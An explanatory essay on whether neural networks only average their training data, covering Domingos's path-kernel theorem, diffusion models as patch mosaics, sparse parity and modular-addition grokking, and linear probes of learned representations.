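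f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ rᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos splits each integral into two factors. The path kernel P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt is the similarity accumulated over the whole of training. The coefficient aᵢ is the average remaining error on example i, with each moment weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ). So

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ)

The formula y = wx² provides an easy check because it has only one weight. Since ∂f/∂w = x², the tangent kernel is x²x′² throughout training. If training starts at w = 0, the error on example i at time t is xᵢ²e^(−82t), which integrates to xᵢ²/82 over the whole of training. Multiplying by the kernel gives each example's contribution to the prediction. At x = 6, the example at x = 1 contributes 36 × 1 × 1/82 ≈ 0.44 and the example at x = 3 contributes 36 × 9 × 9/82 ≈ 35.56, as in the least-squares calculation.

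Domingos thinks the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations. He writes that deep learning relies on features too, "namely the gradients of a predefined function", and that gradient descent only selects among them. He also thinks the theorem explains why networks, like kernel methods, can do badly on inputs far from any training example. But in his account, inputs that are far apart can still be similar according to the path kernel, as the peaks of a sine wave are, so the kernel doesn't just measure surface resemblance.

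### Where the similarity comes from

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found a difficulty with the theorem's coefficients. Training an ordinary kernel machine gives each aᵢ a fixed value for all inputs, but in Domingos's formula aᵢ is an average weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ), so the coefficients change with the input x. They also need not be positive. Domingos acknowledges the dependence on x in a remark after his proof.

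This is a serious weakness, because any function can take this form if the coefficients can depend on x in any way. With N training examples, we could set aᵢ = f(x)/(N · K(x, xᵢ)) wherever the kernel isn't zero, and the sum would equal f(x) for any f. Domingos's coefficients come from the history of training, so they aren't arbitrary in this way. But then the interesting content is in that history, and calling the result a kernel machine adds little. He also offers a version in which every coefficient is −1, but it puts the training errors inside the kernel, which then no longer measures similarity alone. Courtois and colleagues prefer the formula before Domingos splits the integrals. That earlier formula shows that the change in a network's output at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

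If the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training, the aᵢ no longer depend on x. Each aᵢ is then a plain average of the remaining error over time, and the network really is a kernel machine, with a kernel fixed before training. This is called the fixed-feature regime. In the feature-learning regime, the kernel changes during training, and theorists have proved that such networks can learn some functions far more efficiently than any fixed kernel.

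A network small enough to solve by hand shows how the kernel can change. Let

f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where training adjusts a, b₁ and b₂. Suppose that the right answer is always x₁, and that x₂ varies just as much but has nothing to do with x₁. The tangent kernel is

K_t(x, x′) = (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)(b₁x₁′ + b₂x₂′) + a²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

If a starts at 0.1 and both b's start at zero, the kernel is 0.01(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′), which weights the two inputs equally. Gradient descent raises a and b₁ to about 1 and leaves b₂ at zero. The kernel is then about 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, so a match on the relevant input counts twice as much as a match on the irrelevant one. The network learned which input mattered from the training answers, without the designer specifying it.

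In most networks, the kernel also contains the learned representation itself. As Courtois and colleagues note, the last layer usually computes a weighted sum of the activations h(x) in the layer before it. The derivative of the output with respect to those last weights is just h(x), so

K_t(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) + 1 + (terms from the earlier layers)

Two inputs count as similar partly because the network represents them similarly. Domingos is right that the features are gradients of a predefined function, but only the function's form is predefined, and training finds the weights. By his standard, nothing a network computes could count as a learned feature, since the activations also come from a predefined function with learned weights.

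Courtois and colleagues nevertheless side with Domingos because of an experiment in which they trained a network on 10,000 examples to colour in the inside of a shape, given its outline. One short rule for solving the task is to go along each row of pixels and switch between outside and inside at every crossing of the outline. On test shapes like those in training, the network's answers overlapped with the right ones by 99.8%. On a more intricate shape the overlap fell to 51%, so the network had not learned the general rule. They take this as support for the view that a network is a sophisticated kernel machine that interpolates between known cases.

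In another of their experiments, each input was a row of 64 positions with two marks, and the task was to decide whether a central position lay between the marks. Comparing raw inputs does not solve this, because two rows equally close to a third can have different answers. A small network trained by plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples got all 2,016 possible rows right. Domingos's theorem covers this network better than the one that coloured in shapes, which was trained by a more complicated method. If the theorem applies to a network that found a complete solution, it can't be the reason another network failed to find one.

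In practice, training uses steps of finite size and random batches of examples, and the theorem needs corrections for both. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives a correction that is proportional to the step size and gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Random batches add a further term. The proofs require smooth functions, which excludes ReLU, the popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Guo and colleagues also say that a fixed kernel does not fully describe networks of finite size, because the kernel may change during training and depend on the data.

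### Attention as averaging

Transformers contain a step that really is kernel averaging. In an attention layer, learned weights turn the representation of each token into three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. For a token with query q, the layer computes

Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

where j runs over tokens in the input (real models also divide q · kⱼ by a constant). This is the Nadaraya–Watson formula with exp(q · k) as the kernel. If all the keys have the same length, it is even the Gaussian kernel, since exp(−|q − k|²/2) then differs from exp(q · k) only by a factor that cancels out.

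Attention averages over the tokens in the current input, such as a question someone has just typed, not over training examples. Training determines how the model computes queries, keys and values, so the similarity score and the quantities being averaged are both learned. The result then passes through further layers that don't average. Describing attention as smoothing is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that a language model averages its training texts.

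### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

Image generators give the averaging view a much better case. Most of them are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real pictures. A picture x becomes

u = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random noise and α runs from 1, for a clean picture, down to 0, for pure noise. The network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it in many small steps.

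Each step needs a quantity called the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture u would make it more probable. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, review what the ideal score is for a finite set of training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on:

s(u) = (1/(1 − α)) · Σᵢ Wᵢ(u)(√α · xᵢ − u)

Wᵢ(u) = exp(−|u − √α · xᵢ|²/(2(1 − α))) / Σₖ exp(−|u − √α · xₖ|²/(2(1 − α)))

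Here |u − √α · xᵢ|² is the squared difference between the noisy picture u and the scaled training picture √α · xᵢ, summed over all pixels. The Wᵢ are Nadaraya–Watson weights with a Gaussian kernel. They are positive and sum to one, and Wᵢ is the probability that u started out as training picture i. So the ideal score pulls the noisy picture towards a weighted average of the training pictures, using only raw pixels as features.

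But a model with the ideal score could only reproduce its training pictures. A training set of two single-pixel pictures, −1 and +1, shows why. If the noisy value is 0.1, slightly nearer to +1, the weight on +1 is 57% at α = 0.5, 87% at α = 0.9, and all but about two billionths at α = 0.99. As the noise falls, the kernel narrows and the nearer picture gets almost all the weight. The value also moves towards +1, which increases the weight on +1 further. With real pictures, the same feedback ends at a single training picture.

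Diffusion models mostly produce new pictures, so they must fall short of the ideal score. One reason is that training stops too early to reach it. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, report earlier findings that the training time before a model starts copying grows in proportion to the number of training pictures. In their own experiments with up to 16,384 small photographs, larger training sets delayed copying and larger networks started copying sooner. They point out that networks that classify images can fit every training answer perfectly and still do well on new cases, whereas a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly can only reproduce it. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why large models don't copy, and they think the open question is what the models learn before copying would begin.

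Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, suggest that networks learn a smoother version of the weights Wᵢ, so that several nearby training pictures contribute at the end instead of one. As evidence, they cite experiments in which researchers added noise to two training pictures, mixed the results, removed the noise and got something between the two pictures instead of a copy of either. Such smoothing would still be a kind of averaging. But an average of several whole photographs is normally a blur, so smoothing alone doesn't explain how a model can make sharp new pictures.

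### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from convolution, which imposes two restrictions on a network. The first is locality: the score at each pixel can depend only on a patch of the noisy picture around it. The second is translation symmetry, meaning that the same rule applies everywhere. They worked out which function comes closest to the ideal score, in squared error, under both restrictions. At pixel p it is

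s_p(u) = (1/(1 − α)) · Σ_c W_c(u, p)(√α · c₀ − u_p)

The sum now runs over every patch c of the right size from anywhere in any training picture, and c₀ is the pixel at the patch's centre. W_c has the same Gaussian form as before, but compares c with the patch of u around p. The formula is still a strict average, but each pixel has its own weights, so distant parts of a picture can move towards different training pictures.

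Suppose there are only two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model with the ideal score could produce only those two. The formula with patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the colour of the majority of its patch, and the number of these patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture. More generally, Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, each pixel of the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

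They then tested the formula against two kinds of convolutional network, which they trained on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The formula itself needs no training, but they took the patch size from the trained networks. The patch size starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels near the end. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures using r², the share of the variation in one picture that the other accounts for. The median r² was about 0.95 for the best-matched network on each data set, and between 0.89 and 0.96 across the individual comparisons.

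The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as the trousers with three legs or tops with three arms that networks trained on clothes sometimes drew. Because the patches are so small in the late stages, a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

These networks, then, come close to literally averaging their training data. At every step they do roughly what a strict average over patches of raw pixels would do, and the designers supplied the locality and the symmetry by choosing convolution. But repeatedly averaging small patches can produce new pictures. The finished pictures are not averages of training pictures, and many are very different from all of them.

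The match is much looser for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of a picture directly. Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with an existing network that combined convolution and attention, and the median r² fell to 0.77. The ideal score, which only reproduces training pictures, reached 0.48 on the same test, so some of the agreement probably comes only from the broad areas of light and dark that the starting noise determines. In most cases the network drew a recognisable object where the formula produced a jumble of patches with a similar layout. Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of what attention adds, which is a large gap because many diffusion models use it.

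### What else shapes the pictures

Other researchers dispute whether the locality comes from the network's design. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes a formula by Artem Lukoianov and colleagues that also predicts each pixel with a weighted sum of training pictures. It uses the Wiener filter, the best way to remove noise with weighted sums alone, to decide which surrounding pixels to compare. The filter depends on how strongly the pixels in the training pictures vary together. If this is right, the measure of similarity reflects structure in the data, and the designers didn't have to provide that measure.

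There are also reasons why small patches should work well. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), patches large enough to remove noise from real images are also small enough that a training set of reasonable size is sufficient. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that averages over patches approximate trained networks better than the ideal score does, except at the highest noise levels.

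Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither locality nor the data can be the whole explanation. They trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it again, made fairly realistic new faces. Shrinking it four times, which lets each output depend on a larger area, produced mostly copies of training photographs. Shrinking it only twice produced badly distorted faces. Two other changes greatly affected the results without changing the size of that area. With fewer numbers in each layer, the faces lost their sharpness. With a different treatment of the picture's edges, the network generated things without regard to where in the picture they belonged.

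Levine and Weiss's results show how much a diffusion model's success depends on its inductive bias. All the versions had the same training pictures, but only some generated plausible new faces. They conclude that the architecture has to suit the kind of picture. People chose the standard architecture, but they didn't write down what a face looks like.

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the patch theory to pictures in which each pixel takes one of K values and noise replaces some pixels with random ones. The best local prediction is again a strict average over training patches, with each patch weighted in proportion to

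exp(−β · d)

where d is the number of pixels in which it differs from the noisy patch, and β rises as the noise falls. With eight possible values per pixel and 5,000 small colour photographs, the formula and a trained network agreed on the most likely value 92% of the time for patches of 3 by 3 pixels. For patches of 5 by 5 the figure was 89%, and for patches of 7 by 7 it was 82%.

The decline makes sense given how many patches are possible. There are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and 8⁴⁹, or about 10⁴⁴, of 7 by 7. The training photographs contain only about five million patches of either size. As patches get larger, more of those given to the network resemble nothing in its training data, and its answers depart further from the average.

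A related kind of model blanks out pixels instead of changing them at random. Its ideal prediction uses only the training patches that match every visible pixel, and is undefined if none do. Trained networks give sensible answers even then. Bechara and colleagues imitated the networks fairly well by also counting near matches, but they had to fit β to each network's behaviour because the theory no longer determined it.

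### Tracing pictures to their sources

If a generated picture is a blend of training pictures, it might be possible to identify which ones went into it. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Dai and Gifford tested this by asking how much a generated picture would change if one training picture, or everything by one artist, had been missing. Retraining a model for every omission would take far too long, so they built each model from several smaller diffusion models, averaged their outputs, and trained a different combination of these components on each artist's work. With 12 components, for example, there are 924 ways of choosing six, so 744 artists could each have their own combination. Switching off an artist's six components removes that artist's influence completely, while every other artist's work still affects at least one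 of the remaining six.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these models on between 256 and 162,770 pictures. For each generated picture, they kept the starting noise the same and recorded the largest change that leaving out any one part of the training set could cause. That change shrank steadily as the training set grew, whether they left out a single picture, every picture of one person or every picture by one artist. They found the same trend when they retrained 1,280 ordinary diffusion models, each with one picture missing.

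Resemblance was also a poor guide to influence. One model, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture whose closest match was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford says that one way to think about the result is that these models are creative and "not simply copying what they are fed". The experiments are evidence that the models don't usually copy. Dai and Gifford note, however, that even models trained on about a billion pictures produce near-identical copies at a rate of around one in a million.

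But the result isn't evidence against averaging. Removing one person from a national survey barely changes the average height, even though that average depends only on the people surveyed. Dai and Gifford tried to rule out the possibility that omissions mattered less only because they removed a smaller share of the data. They divided handwritten digits at random into 96 groups and left out one group at a time, so the share removed stayed the same as the training set grew. The effect of an omission still shrank, but so would the effect on a plain average, because large random groups resemble one another more closely than small ones do.

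Dai and Gifford's explanation is that the training pictures are redundant, so whatever the model takes from one, it could also get from others. This would fit patch mosaics well, since a patch of blue sky from one photograph can replace a patch from another. If they are right, removing near-duplicates from the training data should make generated pictures easier to trace, and the same loss of traceability should appear in other kinds of model. It is not yet known whether it appears in language models.

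## Do networks build features they were not given?

Some networks stay very close to the fixed-feature regime, in which the tangent kernel never changes, while others develop features they did not have at the start.

### When features stay fixed

Take a network with one layer of m neurons between the input and the output:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

The weights start as random numbers of size around 1. The factor 1/√m is the standard scaling, which keeps the output from growing with m. Moving one weight by a small amount δ changes the output by about δ/√m. Gradient descent moves the weights of all m neurons in helpful directions at once, which changes the output by about m · δ/√m = δ√m. Changing the output by 1 therefore only requires each weight to move by about 1/√m. With a million neurons, that is a thousandth, so each neuron responds to the input almost exactly as it did before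 training.

In the limit of infinite width, training a network amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. That kernel depends on the architecture and not on the training answers. The sceptics are right about networks in this fixed-feature regime, where people settle the features when they choose the architecture and training only fits weights to them.

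Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, describe a related limit in which a network's internal representations don't depend on the training target. A network trained to tell cats from dogs would represent photographs just as it would if it had learned to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. The neural tangent kernel does allow slight changes in the representations. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the change in each neuron vanishes as networks get wider, but the combined change across a layer does not. For example, a million changes of a thousandth each, squared and added up, come to 1. They conclude that a strict division between fixed features and feature learning is too simple. However, the network's output in the limit is exactly that of a fixed kernel, so it has the same limitations despite these changes.

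Lavie and colleagues say that an infinitely wide network's regime depends on how its width, the scale of its starting weights and its learning rate relate. If we divide the sum above by m instead of √m, and raise the learning rate to match, each weight has to move by about 1 however wide the network is, so the network's features change substantially.

In the two-input network from the previous section, f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the kernel that training produces depends on the starting value of a. When a started at 0.1, the final kernel gave the relevant input twice the weight of the irrelevant one. If a starts at 10 instead, b₁ only has to reach 0.1 to give the right answers, and a hardly changes. The final kernel is then about 100.02x₁x₁′ + 100.01x₂x₂′, which gives the two inputs almost equal weight.

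### Three bits out of fifty

The difference between the regimes can be proved on a simple task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of n fair coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the tosses at k fixed positions. The learner has to work out which positions. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possibilities.

The task is hard because the products of any two different triples are uncorrelated. A guess with two of the three positions right therefore agrees with the true answer exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. But each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so after 25 examples there is less than one chance in 1,000 that any wrong triple still fits. A program that checked all 19,600 triples would find the right one easily.

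Now consider a method that has r features, chosen in advance, and can only adjust their weights. We can replace the features with r uncorrelated ones, each with an average square of 1, without changing what weighted sums of them can produce. Call these u₁ to u_r, and call the N = 19,600 possible products φ₁ to φ_N. The share of φᵢ that the features can reproduce is the sum of its squared correlations with the u's. But the φ's are uncorrelated with one another, so the squared correlations of any single u with all of them add up to at most 1. The shares therefore add up to at most r over all N products, which makes the average share at most r/N. If ε is the average squared error that remains, then

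r ≥ N(1 − ε)

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) gives this result in a more general form. For 50 bits and an average error of 10%, it implies the following:

| k | Possible sets of bits | Fixed features needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 1,103 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 17,640 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 207,270 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 1,906,884 |

The same bound applies to the number of training examples. A kernel machine trained on s examples predicts with a weighted sum of s functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, x_s), so it can't do better than s fixed features. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) concludes that the number of features and the number of examples must both grow in proportion to the number of candidate functions. For k = 3, a kernel machine with an average error of 10% would need at least 17,640 examples, although 25 examples contain enough information.

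These are averages over all the triples, and the bound applies to features that people choose without knowing which triple is right. Anyone who knew the right triple could supply its product as a single feature, which would make the problem trivial.

Squared error is a strict standard for a yes-or-no task, but Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, also give a bound for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where y is the right answer and ŷ the prediction. A model that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of 1. Suppose a method computes D features whose combined length never exceeds 1, and gives them weights whose combined length is at most R. If

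DR² < ε² · (number of possible sets of k bits)

then for at least one of those sets, every choice of weights has an expected loss above 1 − ε. When ε is small, that is barely better than always outputting 0.

Barak and colleagues also proved that a trained network can succeed with far fewer neurons. Their theorem covers even k ≥ 2 and odd n of at least order k⁴ log(nk/ε). For some random initialisation and some schedule of learning rates and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), gradient descent trains a ReLU network to an expected hinge loss of at most ε, whichever k bits matter. The network needs a width r of order 2ᵏ k log(k/ε). Training takes at most order k³r²n/ε² steps, each on a fresh batch of order nᵏ log(n/ε) examples.

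The required width doesn't grow with n, whereas the number of fixed features needed grows roughly as nᵏ. But the batches also grow as nᵏ, so the theorem shows that a network can learn with few features, but not that it can learn from few examples. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) derives similar figures from a more general theory.

The case of n = 50 and k = 3 falls outside the theorem because k is odd and n is even, but Barak and colleagues trained networks on it successfully. They also tested networks more systematically, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. For every combination of n and k, each of 15 kinds of network reached 100% accuracy in at least a fifth of 25 trials, given a suitable learning rate. One kind had only 10 ReLU neurons. With 30 inputs, such a network has about 320 adjustable weights, so its tangent kernel has at most that many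 features. There are 27,405 candidate sets for k = 4, so if those features had stayed fixed, they could have reproduced at most about 1.2% of the average target, and the network must have changed them to reach 100% accuracy.

### How gradient descent finds the bits

For most of the training, the error of these networks stays close to chance, then it drops suddenly. This looks like random search, but over a million trials Barak and colleagues saw none of the lucky early successes that random search would produce. They explain the process with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 and whose loss is −yŷ. On average, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes weight i by

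η · E[y xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0)]

where E is the average over all inputs and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, then multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. Longer products are less strongly correlated with whether the sum is positive, provided n is large enough.

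For instance, when n = 5 and the answer is x₁x₂, the step raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ by 3η/16 and lowers the other three by η/16. A single neuron can't compute the answer, so its accuracy isn't informative, but we can already identify the bits that matter from its weights. For larger k the difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes more examples.

A network can also end up using only the relevant bits. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) analyses networks whose neurons raise a weighted sum of the bits to the power k. It proves that in the solution that separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin, every active neuron has weights of equal size on the k relevant bits and zero weight on the others. In its experiments, gradient descent with a penalty on large weights approached this solution.

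Networks have a much bigger advantage when the distribution of the inputs contains information about which bits matter. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach studied a version of the task with such inputs. According to *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021), they showed that a network can reach a small error with a size and a number of steps that grow only as a fixed power of n, even though k grows too. Any kernel method of comparable size has a hinge loss of at least 1/3. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise concludes that structure in the inputs is crucial to this advantage. So the network builds the features, but to do so efficiently it needs data that contain information about them.

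### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a task whose inputs have no useful structure. A small transformer had to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It received each number as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and the rest 0. Any two such lists are equally far apart, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

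The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered all the training pairs correctly, while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights and activations to find out how the network did it. Its first layer turns each symbol a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and raising a by 1 moves the point by an angle w. The later layers combine the points for a and b using the identities

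cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and then score each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the right answer. Adding 113 moves the point around the circle a whole number of times, back to where it started, so the network gets the remainder without a separate step.

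With a single circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.4.

Periodic patterns in a network could be a by-product that its answers don't depend on. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the effect. Five pairs of sine and cosine give ten directions in the space of the middle layer's activations, and the table shows the effect of keeping or removing those directions.

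| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the middle layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the middle layer | 5.27 |

Without these directions, the network did worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Keeping only these directions slightly improved the network. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with formulas made of sines and cosines of a single frequency raised the loss by only 3%. These results would be hard to explain if the network did not compute with the circles.

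### Corrections to the account

Nanda and colleagues showed what the middle layer computes, but not how its ReLU neurons, which can't directly multiply, produce those products. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a related network, whose attention gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had found that this network adds by a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. It averages the two numbers' points on the circle. The average lies along the line at half the summed angle, w(a + b)/2, so the middle layer has to double the angle. The network is literally averaging, but over positions on a circle that it built during training.

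Yip and colleagues found that the neurons double the angle by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once round the circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network they studied most closely, which added modulo 59, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. When they tried to guarantee a limit on the error without running through every input, the best they could prove was 48 to 70%, so their understanding is still incomplete. They trained 151 networks from different random starts, and in 100 of them every neuron read and wrote the same frequency, as this account requires.

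The pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and its direction is lost. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which makes up for this. As a result, the network's outputs fit the original formula, cos(w(a + b − c)), better than the one Zhong and colleagues proposed.

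McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of one method. A number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91, because only one value fits both. Similarly, each neuron in the network's first hidden layer is active only when the answer falls in a certain stretch of its circle, and combining several circles leaves only one possible answer. The researchers found that in networks with one to four layers, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, except in the simplest networks, which use all of them.

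These corrections changed the account of the arithmetic, but the circles survived all of them.

### Where the circles come from

The addition table determines the circles. If a rises by 1, so does the right answer, whatever b is. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show that the statistics driving the early weight changes are built from shifts of this kind. Shifting a wave does not change its frequency, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. In larger networks, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron's contribution to the answer is biased in a way that depends on its frequency and phase, and the biases cancel out when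 there are enough different neurons.

Multiplication is a good test of whether the circles come from the answers, because the inputs can stay the same. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime also arranges the numbers on circles, but in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. With the numbers in that order, multiplying means adding steps: 2 is two steps from 1 and 6 is three steps, so 2 × 6 is five steps away, at 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A number's position in this order is called its discrete logarithm. Earlier researchers had looked for the circles of ordinary addition in such networks and concluded that multiplication used a messier method.

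A fixed kernel can't use such an order in the same way. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks in the fixed-feature regime need a constant fraction of all the pairs to learn modular addition, because they treat the symbols interchangeably. Networks that leave this regime can generalise far better. Nanda and colleagues' experiment shows what such a network can build, but not that it needs fewer pairs, since they used 30% of them.

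### More change does not mean better features

Feature learning does not always help. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on true answers and on randomly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the features, as measured by the tangent kernel, changed about as much in both cases, so a large change in features does not by itself show that a network has discovered structure.

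They also used "staircase" functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new bit. With about 3,000 examples or more, the kernel did change more with true answers. When they multiplied the network's output by 100, that difference disappeared, but the test error stayed much the same. Other measures of feature learning, based on the activations, were no better at predicting which networks would generalise. Göring and colleagues conclude that the strength of feature learning is "fundamentally decoupled" from the quality of the features.

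This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a change in a network's internals as evidence that it has discovered something. It doesn't show that learned features are useless. On the staircase functions, networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than those of their own tangent kernels after about 1,000 examples, and Göring and colleagues attribute this advantage to feature learning. On photographs, the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples, perhaps because its fixed features already suited the task. They ran the shuffling tests on only these two kinds of task. They also define feature quality by how much the network outperforms its kernel, so we can't use this measure to explain why the features helped.

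The parity and addition experiments avoid this difficulty because they identify which features formed, or prove which ones must form, and ablations show that the adding network depends on them. They refute the claim that training can only reweight features that people supplied, since nobody specified which bits mattered for parity or gave the adding network a circular representation of numbers. But people posed both tasks and provided error-free answers. Whoever labelled the parity examples already knew which bits mattered, and mathematicians understood modular arithmetic long before a network learned it.

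## What do probes find inside networks, and when does it count as learned?

The network that learned to add was small enough for researchers to work out its method from the weights. For larger networks, they usually pick a variable they expect to find, such as the position of a ball, and train a simple model, called a probe, to see whether it can predict that variable from the activations.

### How a probe works

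Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS, a network that had learned to predict the next frame of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Probing has four steps:

1. Gather inputs with known values of the variable. Zhang took 10,000 frames and got the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory.
2. Run the trained network on each frame without changing its weights, and record the activations h of one layer.
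3. Using some of the frames, fit a weighted sum w · h + b that predicts the variable v.
4. Test the weighted sum on the other frames.

The score for a numerical variable is usually

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of v)

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that on new data scores below 0. For categories, such as the colour of a piece on a board, researchers report accuracy instead.

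In the best layer of IRIS, the probe scored 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position, 0.58 for its vertical position and over 0.999 for the paddle and the player's score. The probes for the paddle and the player's score could have succeeded without IRIS learning anything, because probes that Zhang fitted to the raw pixels scored 0.999 for the paddle and almost exactly 1 for the player's score.

The pixel probe scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position. A score that far below zero suggests overfitting, since a frame of 64 by 64 pixels with three colours contains 12,288 numbers, more than there were frames to learn from. A weighted sum of pixels can in principle locate a white dot on a black background, by weighting each pixel by its column number. So the result shows only that the network made the ball's position much easier to learn from limited data. Most of the improvement came before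 the part of IRIS that predicts the future. A probe of the first stage, which compresses each frame into 16 tokens, already scored 0.83.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* points out that a linear probe measures what a fixed readout can decode, not what a model uses or contains.

### Floors and ceilings

The pixel probe is an example of a baseline that every probe score needs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two. The floor is the best score obtainable from some simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score obtainable from the whole input. The informative number is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

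U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

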